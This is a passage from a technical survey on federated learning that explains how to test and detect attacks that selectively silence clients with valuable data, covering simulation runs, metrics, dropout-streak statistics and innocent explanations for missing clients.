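| Clients may send false updates | Clipping with upsampling, or the method of Kritharakis and colleagues if the server has trusted data | Too few honest holders respond, or the trusted data leave out the group at risk |

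## Testing a system and telling targeted silence from ordinary dropouts

The damage from silenced clients depends on which clients hold which data, so results from another federation are a poor guide. An operator can simulate training several times on stand-in data, silencing different clients each time. The same simulations can show whether an alarm distinguishes an attack from ordinary network failures.

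### The runs, in order

1. Fix the budget. Decide how much the adversary may silence per round, whether it may change targets, and which groups of data to watch.
2. Train without silencing anyone.
3. Silence randomly chosen clients at the same budget.
4. Silence clients with perfect knowledge of who holds the target data.
5. Silence the clients that a realistic estimator picks, such as loss differences under encrypted traffic.
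6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with several random seeds.

Severi and colleagues ran all of these comparisons with four seeds, and their code is public. In their FashionMNIST experiments with ten silenced clients, random silence lowered accuracy on the target class by only two points, which is the effect of losing updates alone. Choosing the clients from encrypted traffic lowered it by another 40 points. Choosing them with perfect knowledge lowered it by only four more, so encryption gave little protection.

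The random run should differ from the targeted one only in the choice of clients. If the targeted adversary keeps a fixed list, the random one should too, because drawing new clients every round also changes how long each client stays away. Both should silence the same number of clients on average. At ε = 0.8, the candidate list of Su and colleagues allows about 3.5 silenced clients per round by calculation, so a random run that silenced eight every round would be a much harsher attack.

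One random list of clients isn't enough, because the result depends on which clients are on it. Huang, Sohail and colleagues (2023), in *Keep It Simple*, made one site at a time drop out at random. Lowering one client's participation from 50% to 25% reduced accuracy by almost 10%, but accuracy fell by less than 5% when either of two others dropped out. In a small federation, a tester can try every combination. Ten clients form only 45 pairs, and running them all gives both the average result for a randomly chosen pair and the worst fixed pair.

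In a larger federation, perfect knowledge of which clients hold the target class only approximates the worst case. When Severi and colleagues silenced five clients on DBPedia, accuracy on the target class was 6% with perfect knowledge but 1% for an adversary that read the updates. On FashionMNIST, the figures were 32% and 23%. Reading the updates showed which clients improved the model most, which knowing who held the class did not. Chance may explain part of the gap, since each figure is an average of only four trials.

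If accuracy on the target class varies between runs with a standard deviation of five points, a difference between conditions must be about nine points to pass a standard significance test with four runs per condition, or about four points with 16. Using the same data split, starting model and sampled clients in all conditions makes small differences easier to detect.

Testing four conditions with four seeds each takes 16 training runs. Google's next-word model took five days to train, so 16 runs in sequence would take 80 days. A live test would also mean deliberately ignoring real users. Most testers will therefore use a small model in a simulation. Stricker and colleagues expect participant failures to harm larger models more, but they didn't test this.

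### What to record

Measuring accuracy for each class or group can reveal damage that overall accuracy hides. When Severi and colleagues attacked another DBPedia class, its accuracy fell from 54% to 10%, but overall accuracy fell only from 94% to 91%. If a group supplies 1% of the test data, even complete failure on that group lowers overall accuracy by at most one percentage point, which a tester could easily mistake for random variation.

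Estimating accuracy to within five percentage points for even a small group takes about 400 test examples from that group. In one CIFAR-100 experiment by Stricker and colleagues, losing a participant cut the test data from 4,311 images to 1,850 and left only three in the rarest class, so accuracy on that class could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The tester should set the test data aside beforehand so that silencing a client can't remove any of it. Stricker and colleagues also warn that rules such as early stopping, which ends training when the score stops improving, can go wrong if they rely on the remaining participants.

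**The number of rounds needed to reach a set accuracy** measures delay, but the tester should also check that the model stays above that accuracy. In the DBPedia attack that reduced accuracy on one class to 17%, accuracy on that class was still 37% halfway through training. A tester who recorded only when it first reached 30% would have seen a delay and missed the later drop.

**The size of the aggregate update.** An attack can shrink the update and make the model appear to have converged. In the ten-client example, the update falls to zero although the model is not at the optimum. In a simulation, the silenced clients can still calculate their updates, so the tester can compare the aggregate the server used with the one it would have formed from all clients. If the server rescales both in the same way, the difference is the selection bias. The tester also needs to record the number of responding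 clients, because with a fixed β the update also shrinks when fewer clients respond.

For their synthetic data, Su and colleagues plot the share of data silenced in each round, dividing the amount silenced by the amount in an average sample. When datasets differ in size, the tester should also divide by the amount in that round's actual sample. If a round's sample holds half the usual amount and the adversary silences all of it, the first calculation gives 50% and the second gives 100%.

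### Eight missed invitations in a row

In a running system, the operator sees only who failed to respond. Suppose that clients ordinarily fail 10% of the time, the upper end of the range that Bonawitz and colleagues reported. If failures are independent, the chance that a client misses eight particular invitations in a row is

0.1⁸ = 0.00000001

or one in 100 million. Yet a device that someone switched off leaves exactly the same record.

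The calculation is wrong because ordinary failures come in streaks. Suppose instead that a device that misses one invitation has a 90% chance of missing the next. Its long-run failure rate can still be 10%, but its chance of missing eight particular invitations in a row is 0.1 × 0.9⁷, or about one in 21. The tiny probability is therefore evidence against independent failures, but only weak evidence of an attack.

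A shorter streak raises false alarms even when failures are independent. With 100 clients and 200 invitations each, as in the main image experiment of Su and colleagues, chance alone would produce an average of almost two streaks of four or more misses, but only about 0.0002 streaks of eight or more.

A streak of missed rounds is a good reason to contact the client another way. A phone that is switched off can't answer, while a phone whose uploads an adversary blocks may still reach other services and keep a log of finished training and failed uploads. A weak connection can produce the same log, so such a log narrows down the causes but doesn't prove an attack.

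Phones that take part only once have no streaks, so the operator has to compare failure rates between groups, such as regions, languages or device types.

### Attacks that leave failure rates flat

An adversary can keep any one client from standing out by rotating its targets. If it silences one of five groups of clients at a time, for 100 rounds each, as in the rotating attack of Su and colleagues, and clients also fail 10% of the time for ordinary reasons, every client has the same long-run failure rate of 28%.

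This attack still leaves two traces. The overall failure rate rises from 10% to 28%, and when the server samples ten of 100 clients per round, a client misses about ten invitations in a row while its group is silent. The server has to examine recent rounds separately to see this streak. Maric and Abbas recommend using a sliding window for this, and *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* advises checking whether clients disappear at crucial stages of training.

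Maric and Abbas also suggest limiting the weight of clients whose participation rate is unusual, to stop malicious clients from flooding the server. An operator should apply this limit only to clients that take part unusually often, because a silenced client takes part unusually rarely, and limiting its weight when it returns would add to the damage.

If the adversary changes targets every round, the streaks disappear and the only sign left is a higher overall dropout rate. That increase may be hard to notice, since by calculation, silencing about 4% of the phones invited by Google's system would only raise the dropout rate from the bottom of its ordinary range to the top. Under the bound of Su and colleagues, silencing 4% could shift the average update by as much as a fifth of G + σ.

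An attack is also harder to notice if it silences the same clients only some of the time, as in the *random dropout* attack of Qian and colleagues. Severi and colleagues point out that silencing too many clients may reveal that the losses aren't ordinary packet loss.

### Comparing absence with past contribution

Most methods for detecting malicious clients examine something the client sends, so a blocked update gives them nothing to examine. In *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026), the server tracks the losses that clients report and reduces the weight of those whose losses suddenly jump. SafeFL, the method in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), uses past global models to generate synthetic data for detecting malicious clients. It remained effective when only some clients took part in each round, but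 this doesn't show that it can detect silence.

The server therefore has to rely on each client's earlier updates. It can score clients on those updates, then check whether high-scoring clients fail more often than others invited in the same round. Comparing clients within a round controls for outages and daily cycles that affect all clients equally.

This can reveal an attack that no single client's record shows. Take 100 clients, 20 of them with high scores, and let the server sample ten per round for 200 rounds. Clients ordinarily fail 10% of the time, and in every fifth round the adversary silences one high-scoring client if the sample contains any. A calculation gives these expected results:

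| | Without an attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Misses per high-scoring client, out of 20 invitations | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Misses by all high-scoring clients, out of 400 invitations | 40 | 73 |

A client with four misses is unremarkable, since about 13% of clients miss four or more by chance. The total for the 20 high-scoring clients is much more informative. Under the attack, all 100 clients miss about 233 invitations, so those 20 would miss about 47 if absence were unrelated to score. Their total of 73 is about 4.5 standard deviations higher.

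The check depends on accurate scores. Stricker and colleagues calculated Shapley values for four organisations after two rounds and then removed each organisation in turn. The values usually identified the most valuable one. With strongly skewed labels, however, removing an organisation with a negative value harmed the model about as much by the end of training as removing the one with the highest value. An overall score can also miss clients that hold a rare class, so the server needs separate scores for each group it wants to protect. Secure aggregation also weakens the check, because the server then has only shared scores.

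An adversary that chooses which clients to silence based on their current batches can also evade this check, because a client whose current batch is unusual may have an ordinary history.

### Innocent reasons for the same pattern

Clients with valuable data can be more likely to drop out even when nobody is attacking. *FLOSS* (Goetze, Felten and colleagues, 2025) uses three categories from statistics to describe missing data. Data are *missing completely at random* if absence is unrelated to the data. They are *missing at random* if known properties of the device or network explain the absence, as when rural users with poor connections drop out. They are *missing not at random* if absence depends on the missing data themselves, as when users with sensitive data opt out.

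If the model works badly for a group, its members may stop sharing their data, which may make the model even worse for them. To the server, this looks much like an adversary silencing the group. Clients with large datasets may also take longer to train and miss the deadline more often, although their updates are among the most useful. Xiang and colleagues add that availability changes over time, so even a sudden change in who responds may have an ordinary cause.

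An operator can rule out some of these explanations by comparing clients with similar devices, connections and amounts of data. If high-scoring clients still fail more often, an attack becomes more plausible. But comparing only clients in the same region would hide an adversary that blocks a whole region, so the operator should also compare clients across regions.

Missing clients can harm the model whether an attacker silenced them or they dropped out for ordinary reasons. In simulations by Goetze and colleagues, users opted out for reasons related to their data, and adding more clients didn't improve accuracy unless the server corrected for the missing ones. An operator who finds that a group of clients is disappearing should start protecting it without waiting to learn why.

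None of the works discussed here tests an alarm for selective silence, but the six-step procedure provides most of what such a test needs. Targeted runs show how often the alarm detects an attack, and runs with random silence show how often it produces a false positive. The tester should add a harder case without an adversary, in which clients with slow devices or large datasets fail more often. An alarm tested only on random dropouts will probably flag many of these clients as victims of an attack.
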